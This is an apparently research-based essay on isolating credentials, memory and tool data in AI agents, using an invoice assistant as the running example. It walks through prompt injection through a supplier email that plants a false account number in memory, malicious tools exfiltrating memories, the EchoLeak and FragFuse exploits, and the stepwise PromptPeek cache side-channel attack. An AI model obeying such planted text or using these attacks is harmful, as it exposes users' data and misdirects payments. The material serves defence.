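Cancelling the original token may not stop work already in progress. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) points out that the token may already have created other tokens or started a job that no longer checks it. If the company cancels an employee's sign-in token at noon, a payment token issued a few seconds earlier may keep working until its one-minute lifetime ends. A payment that the bank has already accepted for the next morning will go out unless someone cancels it separately. The company therefore needs a record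 of every token and job that came from each approval, and has to wait for each service to confirm that it has stopped.

Open connections cause a similar delay. In Lens, revoking a token prevents new logins, but existing connections continue until they time out. Lens says that its default limit of 30 minutes for idle sandboxes reduces this risk. That helps with an abandoned session, but an attacker who keeps the agent busy may never reach the idle limit. Closing connections as soon as the token is revoked would be safer, but it would interrupt tasks halfway through, and someone would have to find out which payments had already gone out.

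### Protecting the broker

A broker removes credentials from many agents and collects them in one place. Salesloft built Drift as a chat service, but it also held its customers' tokens in one place. A Google analyst told CyberScoop that one token stolen from Salesloft had given the attackers access to the tokens of any organisation linked to Drift. CyberScoop later reported that Salesloft had not explained why it stored the tokens where it did.

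Jin and colleagues call their broker a "high-value target" and propose running it in an enclave. Their prototype doesn't do this, so anyone with full control of its machine could read the keys. An enclave would hide the keys from most such intruders, but it wouldn't stop someone from sending the broker requests that its rules allow.

Dividing the broker limits the damage from a break-in. Microsoft gives each Azure SRE Agent its own identity and its own proxy, so a stolen identity should give access only to the resources one agent can use. This division also creates more services to update and monitor, and a flaw in the software they share can still affect all of them.

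Brokers that work through a proxy also expose more data in plaintext. The Lens proxy decrypts an encrypted request to add a credential, then encrypts the request again for the destination. In an invoice assistant built this way, the proxy would be another component that can read every payment order and every email the assistant fetches. The company can reduce this exposure by sending only calls that need a credential through the proxy and keeping their contents out of the proxy's logs.

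## Separating the memory of different users

A credential broker keeps tokens away from the model, but the invoice assistant can still reveal one employee's data to another through its memory. Suppose a finance department shares one assistant, and the assistant's notes record that one employee is disputing a supplier's bill and another is working on a plan to buy the supplier. If an intern asks about the supplier, a search of all the notes will return both.

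Giving each user a memory compartment that nobody else can read or write keeps every note private by default to the employee whose conversation produced it. The assistant may show a note to other people only if that employee or a company rule has given them access. If notes were shared until someone marked them private, any sensitive note that nobody marked would be exposed. This would happen often, because the assistant writes many notes that no employee ever looks at.

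### Four ways to enforce the boundary

The weakest method keeps everyone's notes in one store and filters each search. An agent usually searches its notes by meaning. A program turns the question and each note into lists of numbers, then returns the notes whose numbers are closest to the question's. The application labels each note with a user's identifier and adds a condition such as `user = employee-417` to the search. Every function that reads the notes has to add this condition, including export tools and nightly summary jobs.

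The database can apply the condition instead. The developer defines a rule once for the whole table, and the database then returns only the current user's rows, even if a query contains no filter. This is called row-level security in PostgreSQL, a widely used database. The application still has to pass the current user's identity to the database.

Giving each user a separate store avoids keeping everyone's memories in a shared table. Brethof AI, which sells memory for agents, gives each customer a separate database. Its *brethof-brain security* contrasts this with "a filter someone has to remember to write" and says the company tests every release with two real accounts to confirm that neither can see the other's data. But if the customer is a company, its employees may still share one database. Thousands of small databases are also harder to update and back up than one large one, and an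 administrator can read them all.

The strongest method also encrypts each user's store with a separate key. The lists of numbers need encryption too, because they reveal something about the text. The program has to decrypt them before searching, which takes time if the memory is large.

| Method | A typical programming error | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Filter on a shared store | One function searches without the filter | Matching notes from every user |
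| Rules in the database | The application reuses a connection without changing the current user | The previous user's notes |
| Separate store for each user | The application opens the wrong store | All the notes of one other user |
| Separate key for each user | The application opens the wrong store | Encrypted notes that it can't read |

A missing filter is also hard to notice, because the other users' notes are relevant to the question and the answer looks normal.

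The stronger methods can fail in worse ways than the typical failures listed in the table. If the application connects to the database with an administrator's account, the database may skip its access rules and return every user's notes. Separate keys add little protection if the program uses the same variable to choose both the store and the key, because one wrong identifier then opens both. The key service should instead identify the user from the sign-in token, which the program can't change.

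### How ChatGPT, Claude and Mem0 bind memory to an account

*Isolated but Exposed* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) surveys how three commercial systems separate their users' memories. In ChatGPT, each memory belongs to the signed-in account, and no other account can access it. Team and Enterprise workspaces add a boundary around the organisation, and their administrators can set how long data are kept. Claude's memories are likewise private to one account.

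Mem0, a memory service that developers build into their own agents, can separate memories by user, agent, session and application. It keeps all memories in the same physical storage and separates them by filtering on their identifiers. According to Gao and colleagues, a search with one user's identifier never returns another user's memories.

They conclude that such isolation makes it impossible "by construction" for one user to extract another's memories. That claim is too strong for Mem0, where the separation depends on every search using the right identifier. If the invoice assistant passed the wrong one, a working filter would still return the wrong employee's notes. For ChatGPT and Claude, the survey describes who may read a memory but not how the companies store it, so it doesn't show how much a single error could expose.

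Several people can also share one account. If three employees use the same login for the invoices mailbox, they share the memory bound to that account. And binding memory to an account doesn't control where the agent sends it. In the researchers' own attack, the agent sent a user's memories to a malicious tool.

### Google's plan for encrypted memory

Private AI Compute, Google's enclave-based inference service, discards a user's data when the session ends, according to Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025). An assistant running on it therefore can't remember last week's conversation unless the phone sends the relevant parts again. On 23 September 2026, Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026) announced a design for the service with a separate key for each user.

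*Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a planned design in which each user gets an encrypted database in Google's cloud and only the user's devices hold the keys. When the model needs the memory, the device opens an encrypted channel to an enclave. The enclave decrypts the data in isolated memory, answers the request, saves anything new and re-encrypts the database.

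The memory was still a plan in September. Google gave examples, such as reading assembly instructions through smart glasses and later opening them on a laptop, but presented them as possibilities, not features users could try. The company had already published an updated technical brief, a public record of its server software and the results of an independent audit.

If Google builds it this way, a program that opens the wrong database will read only ciphertext. The notes are still readable inside the enclave during a request. A bug that mixed up two users' sessions could expose them, as could the attacks on enclaves that researchers have demonstrated. Keeping the keys on devices also limits what an agent can do alone. An invoice assistant that checks for overdue bills at night couldn't read its notes while the employee's phone was off, unless she had left a key with the service. If she lost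 all her devices, she would lose the memory too, unless Google provided a way to recover the keys.

### Checking access before the model reads anything

A company might instead let the model read all the notes and instruct it not to reveal anything the current user shouldn't know. Liu (2026) argues in *Authorization Before Context* that this is too late. Even if the model leaves a note out of its answer, the note has already reached the model server and possibly the logs, and a planted instruction could make the model put it into a tool call. Checking the answers doesn't reliably reveal this exposure, because a model may give a harmless answer even when its context contained forbidden data.

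Liu's system is for an assistant that has one owner but also talks to other people. It records who was present when it learned each fact and calls this group the fact's audience. Before each turn, a program outside the model looks up who is in the conversation now. If V is this group and Aud(m) is the audience of note m, the note may enter the context window only if

V ⊆ Aud(m)

The program admits a note only if everyone now present was in the note's original audience. Suppose the finance manager owns the assistant and discusses a disputed bill with one employee. The assistant can use its note of that discussion when the two of them talk to it again, even in a different channel. If the intern joins, the program leaves the note out because the intern wasn't in the original audience. If the program can't determine who is present, it admits only notes marked as public.

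A label naming a single user couldn't distinguish the employee's private conversations with the manager from the group's channel. The employee takes part in both, so a search for "notes about this employee" would return facts from each.

The rule also limits how far planted text can spread. If an email brings a false account number into the conversation between the manager and the employee, only those two can see the resulting note. It can still mislead them, but it can't reach the rest of the department.

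New notes are also safe if the assistant gives each one the same audience as the current conversation. Everyone in that conversation was allowed to see every note in the context window, so a summary of those notes can't reach anyone who was barred from one of them. But if a program summarises many conversations overnight, the summary is safe to show only to people who were in the audience of every source, which may mean only the owner.

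Liu tested the system on 79 synthetic scenarios, including attempts to obtain private facts in a shared channel, contradictory information about who was present, and planted notes. In all 79, the permitted facts entered the context window and no forbidden fact did. In the 16 scenarios that required it, the system fell back to public notes.

Liu acknowledges that the zero follows from the rule and isn't a measured rate of failed attacks. The comparison system had no access rule, so it included the forbidden facts by design. The test is more useful as a check that the software applies the rule wherever it reads memory.

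Separating users' memory is hard because the assistant has three kinds of it. The assistant retrieves recent messages only from the current conversation. It limits its search of long-term summaries to the permitted audiences, which is better than fetching the ten closest notes and then discarding eight that the user isn't allowed to see. The third kind is a graph of people, companies and facts about them. Its summary of a supplier may combine facts from several conversations without recording which conversation each came from, so the system shows such summaries only to the owner.

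The rule depends on the chat service reporting correctly who is present, and it sometimes makes the assistant withhold too much. If the manager tells two employees the same fact in separate conversations, the assistant can't mention it when both are in the room. Liu accepts this because the assistant would otherwise have to judge from the content what people already know, and could get it wrong.

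### Sharing notes within a team

Private notes also make an assistant less useful to a team. If one employee discovers that a supplier always sends its credit notes separately, that information would help everyone who pays that supplier. When each user's memory is strictly separate, each employee has to teach the assistant the same thing.

*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (Bhattarai and Vu, 2026) describes how an agent's shared memory can expose one user's work to another in a research group. One scientist uses the group's agent for crystallography experiments. The agent learns her preferred methods and settings and writes them into a shared "playbook" to improve its future work. When a colleague later asks what the group is working on, the agent's summary of the playbook reveals her unpublished research, even though nobody has attacked the system or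 broken an access rule.

The example is hypothetical, but the problem seems realistic because the agent saves whatever improves its work and can't tell whether the person who wrote it would mind. Removing her name wouldn't help much in a small group, where the settings alone may show who is studying what.

Bhattarai and Vu propose giving every item an information label, which rules outside the model enforce. The three levels in their example are untrusted, internal and confidential. Before the agent stores, retrieves or outputs an item, a program compares the item's label with that of its destination. Three levels wouldn't be enough for the playbook, since the scientist and her colleague may both have access to internal data. The label would also have to include the people or the project. Someone has to decide when a note may move from a private compartment to the shared one. The simplest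 rule is to ask the note's author, who can agree to share the remark about credit notes and refuse to share the one about the disputed bill.

Liu's audiences also stay fixed once the assistant records a note, which is a problem when teams change. A new employee can't see anything the team discussed before she arrived, and someone who has changed departments can still get the old notes. *Collaborative Memory*, a 2025 system by Rezazadeh and colleagues, allows permissions to change. As Liu describes it, the system keeps a shared store with a record of each item's origin, and uses a graph of permissions for agents and resources to filter the items before building the context window. If the company updates the graph when an employee changes departments, the next search can follow the new permissions.

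This flexibility requires someone to keep the graph up to date. The system assumes the graph is correct, so a permission that nobody removed will expose notes just as a missing filter would. The system also redacts parts of items, whereas Liu's system leaves out the whole item. Redaction preserves more useful information but may leave a sensitive detail in the text.

### Leaks through the model server's cache

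Even if a company keeps each user's notes completely separate, they can still leak below the application, through the KV cache that some providers share between users. An enclave doesn't prevent this leak, because the attacker is an ordinary customer sending requests to the same server.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *I Know What You Asked*, developed the PromptPeek attack, which recovers another user's prompt one token at a time. It relies on the order in which replies arrive. Suppose the attacker already knows that a prompt begins "Pay the invoice from":

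1. The attacker runs a language model locally to suggest likely next tokens and prepares one request for each, consisting of the known text and the guess.
2. The attacker sends a batch of dummy requests, which consist of the known text and a very unlikely token. These keep the server busy, so later requests have to queue. The guesses follow, and then a second batch of dummies.
3. The server sorts the queue by how many tokens of each request are already in the cache. The dummies match completely, because the server has just processed identical ones. A correct guess also matches completely, thanks to the victim's prompt, while a wrong guess falls one token short.
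4. The reply to a correct guess therefore arrives before those to the second batch of dummies, and the replies to wrong guesses arrive after them. The attacker adds the correct token to the known text and starts again.

The researchers ran the attack on their own server, with a Llama 2 model of 13 billion parameters on one NVIDIA A100. They reported average success rates of 95% without prior knowledge and 99% when the attacker knew the template around the user's data. Both figures count partly recovered prompts as successes. The shares of fully recovered prompts are lower, especially without the template:

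| Type of prompt | Fully recovered, no prior knowledge | Fully recovered, template known | Average guesses per prompt, template known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 forms with blanks to fill in | 31% | 94% | 3,115 |
| 153 prompts that assign the model a role | 78% | 99% | 1,234 |
| 1,000 short instructions | 90% | 99.7% | 948 |

Knowing the prompt template helps the attacker a great deal, and an invoice assistant probably uses the same one for every employee. In one example, the attacker needed only 60 guesses to learn a user's sex, age, weight and height from a fitness prompt. Wu and colleagues report this as 60 requests in total, but they left out the dummy requests. Their server handled 16 requests at a time, and the method needs more than 16 dummies before the guesses in each round and more than 16 after. With one guess per round, as in this test, 60 guesses would take at least 2,100 requests.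 A provider could notice so many nearly identical requests.

The attack also has to finish before the server discards the victim's text. When the researchers simulated more users, the attacker recovered less of each prompt once there were more than 200. Each simulated user sent only 40 requests every three hours, so 200 users together sent less than one request per second. A commercial service is much busier and may send the attacker's requests to a different GPU from the victim's. The researchers left tests on a public cloud for later work.

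Wu and colleagues attacked SGLang, which compares cached text token by token, so their success rates don't carry over directly to servers that match whole blocks, such as vLLM.

Attacks that measure how long each reply takes also work less well on a busy server. *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels* (Abu Bakar, 2026) tested pairs of requests on a vLLM server, one with its text in the cache and one without. The cached request was faster in 79% of pairs under normal traffic but only 63% when two additional programs kept the server busy, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

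Abu Bakar doesn't regard a busy server as a defence, and an attacker can compensate for the load by repeating the measurement. If the attempts were independent, a majority vote over nine pairs, each as accurate as a single pair on the busy server, would be right about 80% of the time. That is roughly as good as a single pair under normal traffic. Repetition takes time, though, because each guess is also cached and has to leave the cache before the attacker can test it again.

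The direct remedy is to give each user a separate cache. vLLM supports this with a request field called `cache_salt`, available since version 0.9 according to *Governing the KV Cache* (2026). The server reuses cached values only between requests with the same salt. The orchestrator should choose a random salt for each employee and keep it secret, because an attacker who can guess the salt can share that employee's cache.

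The drawback of separating users' memory is that the server has to process and store the same text once for each user. Chu, Shen and colleagues (2025) found in *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* that users waited 2.3 to 8.9% longer for the first token of an answer with a 13-billion-parameter model, and 8.3 to 38.9% longer with a 70-billion-parameter one.

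*CachePrune* (2026), by contrast, finds that separate caches lose most of the benefit of caching. The difference may come from the kind of requests. Chu and colleagues examined a set of long conversations in which users could reuse 31% of their text from their own earlier requests and only 9% from other people's. In a set of single tasks, users could reuse nothing from their own requests and 63% from other people's. An invoice assistant is more like the long conversations because it resends its accumulated text at every step, which a separate cache still speeds up.

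Chu and colleagues also built SafeKV, which keeps each piece of text private until a series of detectors has found nothing sensitive in it, and only then shares it. SafeKV makes the text private again if the pattern of requests looks like an attack. It reduced the added wait by up to 41% compared with fully separate caches. But the detectors may not recognize a supplier's name or a disputed amount as sensitive. For the invoice assistant, sharing only the developer's instructions and the tool descriptions would be safer, because they are the same for everyone and contain no employee's data.

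## Separating the sessions and tasks of one user

Even if no employee can read another's notes, the invoice assistant can still use an employee's data in the wrong place. Suppose an employee asks it on Monday about the side effects of a drug she has started taking. On Tuesday she has it email a supplier about a late payment, and it mentions her medication in the apology. This breaks no rule about who may read which memory, because both requests came from the same person.

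Preventing this requires dividing one user's memory into compartments. A session is one continuous conversation with the agent. Gao and colleagues distinguish short-term memory, which holds the recent steps of a session and starts empty each time, from long-term memory, a database that accumulates entries across sessions. A task is a piece of work with its own purpose, such as settling a disputed bill. A task can take several sessions and a session can contain several tasks, so separating sessions doesn't necessarily separate tasks.

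### Fresh environments, projects, expiry dates and promotion rules

The orchestrator can start a new container or small virtual machine for each session, load only the files that the session needs, and destroy everything at the end. This deletes downloaded invoices and any program that a planted instruction left on the disk. Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent goes further and starts a new process for each tool call. But a fresh environment doesn't affect text that the orchestrator has already saved elsewhere, such as the conversations that Azure SRE Agent stores.

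The assistant needs to save some text to handle a dispute that lasts three weeks. It can keep its notes in a compartment for that project and search only there when the employee returns to the dispute. Mem0 supports such boundaries by separating memory by session and application. The employee or the orchestrator should choose which project a conversation belongs to before the model reads anything, because planted text can influence the model's choice. Even then, a medical question asked in the middle of the invoice project will end up among the invoice notes.

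Notes can also have an expiry date, after which the search skips them and a cleanup program deletes them. An approval for one payment could expire when the payment goes out, and a supplier's opening hours after a year. Any fixed period should run from when someone last confirmed the note. If each use extended it, a false account number that the assistant looked up every month would never expire. The retention settings in ChatGPT's Team and Enterprise workspaces are a coarser version of this.

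A promotion rule determines which notes may leave the session and enter long-term memory. For the invoice assistant, it could be:

promote the note if type ∈ {supplier contact, payment procedure} ∧ source ∈ {employee, supplier database} ∧ employee confirms

Everything else disappears with the session. The drug question fails the first condition, and an account number from an email fails the second.

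### What assistants keep from a single task

Many commercial assistants save information about users by default unless the user objects. *FORGETMENOT* lists seven products with long-term memory, and only Mistral's leaves the feature off until the user turns it on. For the paper's audit, researchers invented two people with 83 personal details each and included the details in ordinary requests, such as help with an email, without ever asking the assistants to remember anything. After the researchers deleted the chat history but not the saved memory, ChatGPT could still produce 81% of the details and Claude 31%.

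Some assistants seem to have a kind of promotion rule, since they save more when a text contains words such as "remember this". The rule is easy to trigger by accident. When the researchers pasted in documents that happened to contain such words, Copilot's share rose from 40% to 65% and Claude's from 31% to 47%. An assistant can't easily tell the user's own words from those in a pasted document, so a button the user has to press is a safer form of consent.

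Expiry dates depend on deletion, which was unreliable. The researchers deleted the history and the saved memory, waited 48 hours and asked again. After the ordinary conversations, ChatGPT still answered 27% of direct questions correctly, while Gemini answered none. Copilot answered 24% correctly after the ordinary conversations but only 2% after those with pasted documents. Such a large difference within one product suggests that deletion works inconsistently, though two invented people are too few to tell how often it works.

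Without a strict rule, a memory also fills up with guesses. In a small pilot, *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) followed two invented users through eight rounds of conversation. From three initial facts, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.1 built profiles of more than 120 inferred attributes. The models were instructed to retain earlier entries, which favoured growth, but two smaller models given the same instructions dropped 70 to 82% of their entries from one round to the next.

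### Remembered facts in messages to other people

In *CIMemories*, Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025) measured how often models put a remembered fact into a message where it doesn't belong. They generated ten profiles with about 147 personal details each and paired each profile with about 46 tasks, such as applying to a loan officer for a loan. For each task, the model received all the profile's details as memories and wrote the message. The same detail could be necessary in one message and inappropriate in another. On average, about 7 details were necessary for a task and 84 were inappropriate.

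The researchers decided which were which by asking GPT-5 to judge each detail from the viewpoints of three kinds of people, ranging from very protective of their privacy to unconcerned. They counted only the details on which all three agreed. This limits the test to fairly clear cases, but GPT-5 was also one of the models tested, which may have helped its score.

| Model | Details revealed where they should not be | Necessary details included |
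|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | 25% | 57% |
| o3 | 39% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 59% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44% | 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46% | 53% |
| Mistral 7B | 57% | 47% |
| Qwen3 32B | 69% | 58% |

The first column shows a worst case over many messages. The model wrote five versions of each message, and a detail counts as revealed if it appeared in any version for any task that ruled it out. A detail with probability p of appearing in each of n messages appears at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A typical detail was off limits in about 26 tasks, or 130 messages counting every version, so a 1% chance per message would give a 73% chance of being revealed at least once. GPT-5's 25% is compatible with a 0.2% chance per message. With 84 forbidden details in memory, that is still about one leaked detail in every five or six messages.

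The leaks also varied from one attempt to the next. After 40 tasks, GPT-5 had revealed 9.6% of the details with one version of each message and 25% with five versions. The percentage would not have risen if every version had leaked the same details. An employee who finds one email harmless therefore learns little about whether the next one is safe.

Mireshghallah and colleagues conclude that models leak less mainly by saying less. The table supports this only weakly, because GPT-5 leaked less than six of the other models and included more of the necessary details than five of them. Their test of privacy instructions supports it better. With stricter wording, GPT-5 leaked less but also left out more of what the recipient needed.

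Another of their experiments supports compartments more directly. They kept the number of necessary details in the memory constant and gradually added inappropriate ones. Violations rose steadily, while the share of necessary details in the messages stayed the same. A project boundary does the reverse: it removes details the task doesn't need before the model sees them.

Separation can't prevent every leak, because many leaked details belong to the same area of life as the task. In messages to a university's financial aid office, GPT-5 included 82% of the necessary financial details but also revealed 14% of the unnecessary ones. A compartment for money matters would have held both kinds. In the invoice project, a boundary keeps the drug out of the email to the supplier, but not the employee's private remark that the company would accept a smaller discount.

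These models are from 2024 and 2025, had no tools, and each wrote a single message. *FORGETMENOT* provides newer evidence from a real product, Gemini, which could send email on its own. In 32% of the tests, its messages revealed remembered details to the recipient that weren't in the current conversation. Of the 83 details, 59 leaked at least once. The researchers designed the prompts to trigger leaks, so ordinary use should produce fewer.

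### Remembered facts in unrelated answers

A memory can also distort an answer that only the user sees. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, February 2026) tested 18 models on 200 questions, each accompanied by 4 to 16 memories, including irrelevant ones from other areas of life. A model might, for instance, build its answer about a knee injury around the user's school days. The failure rate was highest, at 61%, when memories about education accompanied health questions.

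The median model failed on 53% of the questions. GPT-5.2 did best, failing on 4%, while Claude Opus 4.5 failed on 18%, Gemini 3 Pro on 60% and a reasoning version of Qwen3 on 91%. A question counted as failed if any of three answers used a memory inappropriately, so the median model's failure rate for a single answer is between 22% and 53%. The researchers also searched for combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, so everyday rates should be lower, as they acknowledge.

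The researchers then tried to keep irrelevant memories away from the models. One filter admitted only memories close enough in meaning to the question. At its strictest setting, inappropriate use fell from 50% to 0%, but the models failed to make proper use of a helpful memory in 97% of cases, up from 20%. Using a second language model to pick the relevant memories had smaller effects, cutting inappropriate use from 50% to 31% and raising failures to use helpful memories from 19% to 27%.

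Similarity to the user's question is a poor boundary for separating stored notes. A note that a supplier closes in August may share few words with "Why hasn't my payment arrived?", yet it answers the question. A project boundary would let the assistant find that note, because it groups notes by what the employee was working on when the assistant wrote them.

Better models could make boundaries less necessary, and GPT-5.2's 4% is encouraging. But the same model failed to use helpful memories properly in 23% of cases, compared with 2% for Claude Opus 4.5. Later training can also undo a model's good behaviour, while a boundary outside the model still works. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) reports that a model fine-tuned to be more helpful may start volunteering private information, such as mentioning an inheritance dispute in a visa application.

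### How one bad input becomes a lasting one

Suppose the white text in the supplier's email contains a false account number and an instruction to remember it. Without long-term memory, the text can mislead the assistant only while the email is in its context window. If the assistant saves a note, the note records the number in the assistant's own words, perhaps without mentioning the email. In next month's session, the assistant retrieves the note and treats the number as established, and a summary of that session may repeat it. Deleting the email doesn't remove the note, so the attacker doesn't have to send another email.

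Gao and colleagues showed how much a malicious tool can gain from this persistence, even when each user's memory is strictly separate. The tool works through the victim's own agent, which is allowed to read the victim's memory, so separating users does not stop it. They gave an agent 200 records of medical conversations. The tool obtained 80% of them when the agent called it often, and 47% when users triggered it only 20 times. In another test, a single use influenced later sessions, and the tool obtained up to about 80% of the records during the next 200 everyday questions, which were on a topic chosen to suit the attack. The share fell to 42% when the questions were only loosely related to that topic.

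A memory design that summarised entries and controlled retrieval more tightly lowered the first figure from 80% to 55%. The attack also worked on two commercial agent platforms, Dify and Coze, where most configurations lost more than half of the records.

Boundaries within one user's data should limit such an attack. If the session ends and nothing moves to long-term memory, the attacker's influence ends too. If a note gets through, a project boundary limits what the agent can retrieve for the tool, and an expiry date limits how long the note lasts. The rule for promoting notes to long-term memory matters most, because it determines whether a single bad session can affect later ones. It should run outside the model, since a model that has just followed a planted instruction is unreliable at selecting what to keep.

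Users can also exploit agents' persistent memory. In *FragFuse*, Rao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) got forbidden requests past agents' access checks by using what the agents remembered from earlier, harmless-looking conversations. The agents completed the harmful task in 41% of cases on average.

### What narrow memory keeps private and what it forgets

*Who Remembers What?* (Wang, Unal and colleagues, November 2026) measures the benefits and drawbacks of narrow memory. Its compartments separate the agents that one person uses, such as a coding assistant for work and another for personal projects. They don't separate sessions, so the results apply only by analogy to an assistant that does.

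The MIXUA system files each note in one of four scopes: one user with one agent, one user with all their agents, one agent with all its users, or everyone. Five invented users and seven agents worked through programming and spreadsheet tasks in three rounds. Each user also stated some preferences in the first round, such as a date format for the written summary, and never repeated them.

| Where the system could store notes | Gain in tasks passed, compared with no memory | Preferences followed |
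|---|---|---|
| One user with one agent | 4.3 points | 80% |
| One user with all their agents | 8.8 points | 37% |
| Everyone | 11.5 points | 11% |
| All four scopes | 15.3 points | 90% |

The first two rows show the trade-off for a single user. Sharing notes among her own agents doubled the gain in tasks passed, because a lesson from one agent helped the others. But the agents followed her preferences less than half as often. Some preferences differed from agent to agent, and the shared store had nearly filled its space in the context window, so notes about tasks presumably crowded out the preferences. When everything is kept separate, each agent has to learn the same lesson for itself.

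The researchers also built tests, called scope probes, for situations in which a narrow scope should matter. In one, a user asked a single agent to keep a project's codename, server name and ticket prefix to itself. In the other, one agent needed a setting for building software that was wrong for the other agents. The researchers ran each test with the relevant narrow scope and without it:

| Scope probe | With the narrow scope | Without it |
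|---|---|---|
| Work details reach the user's personal tasks on other agents | 22% | 95% |
| The chosen agent recalls all three work details | 85% | 80% |
| Other agents see a build setting that is wrong for them | 44% | 67% |
| The build succeeds, normal space for notes | 93% | 85% |
| The build succeeds, space for about one note per scope | 89% | 40% |

Separation did better on every probe and did not make the chosen agent forget anything. Its advantage in recall was two probes out of 40, which could be chance. Without the narrow scope, the system could still write a condition into the note, such as "when this user works with agent X", but this did little to protect the work details because every agent could read the note.

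The design of the probes favours separation, though. On the ordinary tasks, removing either narrow scope lowered the gain by at most half a point, whereas removing the scope that covers everyone cut it from 15.3 points to 9.0. Separation is therefore the better default for personal details and for instructions that apply in one place, while general lessons about doing a task are worth sharing.

MIXUA confines any note marked as private to the user's own two scopes, but a language model chooses between them. The 22% that still leaked presumably did so because the model chose the wider scope too often. The boundary between users doesn't depend on this choice, and at most 0.02% of checks found that a planted private fact had crossed it. However, agents had opened the files containing those facts in no more than 26% of attempts, so many checks could not have found a leak.

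Strict separation also fails on questions that span several areas of life. In *JARVIS-Bench* (2026), which tested 54 models as personal assistants, accuracy rose steadily as the models received more of the user's history, including on questions that combine areas such as work and social life. An assistant that can't see the employee's hospital appointment may book a supplier visit for the same morning. Splitting a memory can also make individual notes unintelligible. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) describes a profile in which one entry introduces a man by name and later entries call him only "he". If the first entry goes into a different compartment, the model can't tell who the later entries are about.

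The assistant can recover some of this by asking for access. When the employee wants to plan a visit around her appointments, the orchestrator could request her health notes for that session and close them again afterwards. For lessons that prove useful more than once, Wang and colleagues tested a review that moved notes to wider or narrower scopes after each round. The review raised the gain from 15.3 to 16.3 points. It also lowered the rate at which checks found one user's preferences in another's memory, from 4.8% to 3.6%. In one case, two agents had noted the same convention, and the review made it available to all of that user's agents.

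An invoice assistant could likewise promote a note that appears in two projects, such as a supplier's habit of sending credit notes separately. Promoting an account number on that basis alone would be dangerous, because a fraudster can send the same false number twice.

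## Separating what each tool can learn

Within a single task, the results from all the invoice assistant's tools enter one context window, even when its memory is divided by user and project. A line in an email can therefore change the payment the model requests, and an account number from the database can end up in an outgoing message.

*Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar mixing in the Model Context Protocol, where the client connects to several tool servers at once and presents their tools to the application as one list. The application can ask the user to approve a tool call, and this approval is often the only safeguard.

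EchoLeak, the 2025 exploit in which one email made Microsoft Copilot send out sensitive data, depended on this mixing. It fits what Bhattarai and Vu call the "Lethal Trifecta", in which an agent reads untrusted input, has access to private data and can act on the outside world. Removing any one of these would stop such an attack, but the invoice assistant needs all three, so its developer has to control what passes between them.

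### A tool's code, its credentials and its data

A sandbox only determines where a tool's code runs, so it stops a malicious PDF reader from opening the payment tool's files. Credentials determine which services the tool may use, so a token limited to the mail server does not work at the bank. Neither controls which data the model passes to the tool, so a tool in its own sandbox is not fully separated from the others.

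A mail tool with its own sandbox and a narrow token will still send other suppliers' account numbers if a planted instruction makes the model copy them into a message. Giving the model references instead of the actual values would protect the account numbers, but this doesn't work for prose that the model has to read.

### Labels for secrecy and trust

Information-flow control, a method from the 1970s, uses labels on data to restrict where the data may go. *SPA* (2026) explains that it combines secrecy rules, which keep sensitive data from people who aren't allowed to read it, with trust rules, which keep unreliable data from influencing important actions.

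In the simplest version, each item has a label (t, s), where t is trusted or untrusted and s is public or secret. When a program or a model makes something new out of two items, the result gets the more restrictive value of each:

(t₁, s₁) ⊔ (t₂, s₂) = (max(t₁, t₂), max(s₁, s₂)), with trusted < untrusted and public < secret

The result of combining two items is untrusted if either item was untrusted, and secret if either was secret. Secrecy can also be recorded as a list of the people who may read an item. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) combines two such lists by keeping only the people who appear on both. A summary is then safe to show only to people who may read all its sources, as with the audiences in Liu's system.

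Costa and colleagues describe two basic rules for tool calls:

- An action with consequences, such as a payment, may run only if its label is trusted.
- A tool may send data to a group of recipients only if every recipient is on the data's list of readers.

Trust and secrecy need separate scales. An email from a stranger that contains a supplier's prices is both untrusted and confidential, and the single scale in Bhattarai and Vu's example can't represent both.

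The difficulty with labels appears as soon as a session contains different kinds of data. Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AgentKernel*, give this example:

| Item | Trust | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| A preference the user stated | Trusted | Public |
| A private email | Trusted | Secret |
| An excerpt from a web page | Untrusted | Public |
| The whole session | Untrusted | Secret |

The session is both untrusted and secret, even though no single item in it is both. The assistant can't make a payment because the session is untrusted, and it can't write to anyone outside because the session is secret. Even the user's harmless preference, say for short emails, would get both labels if the assistant saved it from this session. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this "label explosion". Once every item has every label, the labels no longer distinguish one item from another.

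### Labelling each item in AgentKernel

AgentKernel, a design for an agent operating system, avoids this for stored memories by labelling each one separately:

1. It divides the conversation into segments with a known source.
2. It extracts candidate memories.
3. For each candidate, it determines which segments support it.
4. It searches for the least restrictive label under which the memory is still valid.
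5. It stores the memory with that label, or with several labels if none of them is less restrictive than the others.

The preference in the table then stays trusted and public, because it depends only on the user's own statement. If a supplier's phone number appears in both the private email and the web page, it could have either of two labels: trusted and secret, or untrusted and public, depending on which source the assistant relies on.

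Labelling the whole session is crude but safe, whereas the reliability of AgentKernel's labels depends on how accurately memories are matched to segments. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could write text that blurs the boundary between sources and so gets too lenient a label. An email that quotes the employee's own words around a false account number might do this. They have not yet measured the system's performance, and they leave its resistance to such attacks as an open problem.

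The procedure also applies to what the assistant saves from a session, but during the session the model still reads the email, the web page and the preference together.

### CaMeL: planning before reading

CaMeL, a 2025 system, uses two models. One receives only the employee's request and writes a short program that fixes the order of the tool calls. The other reads the email and extracts values for the program, but it can't call tools. The email can't add a payment to the program, because the program is finished before the second model reads the email. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes this as isolating control flow, which determines what the agent does, from data flow.

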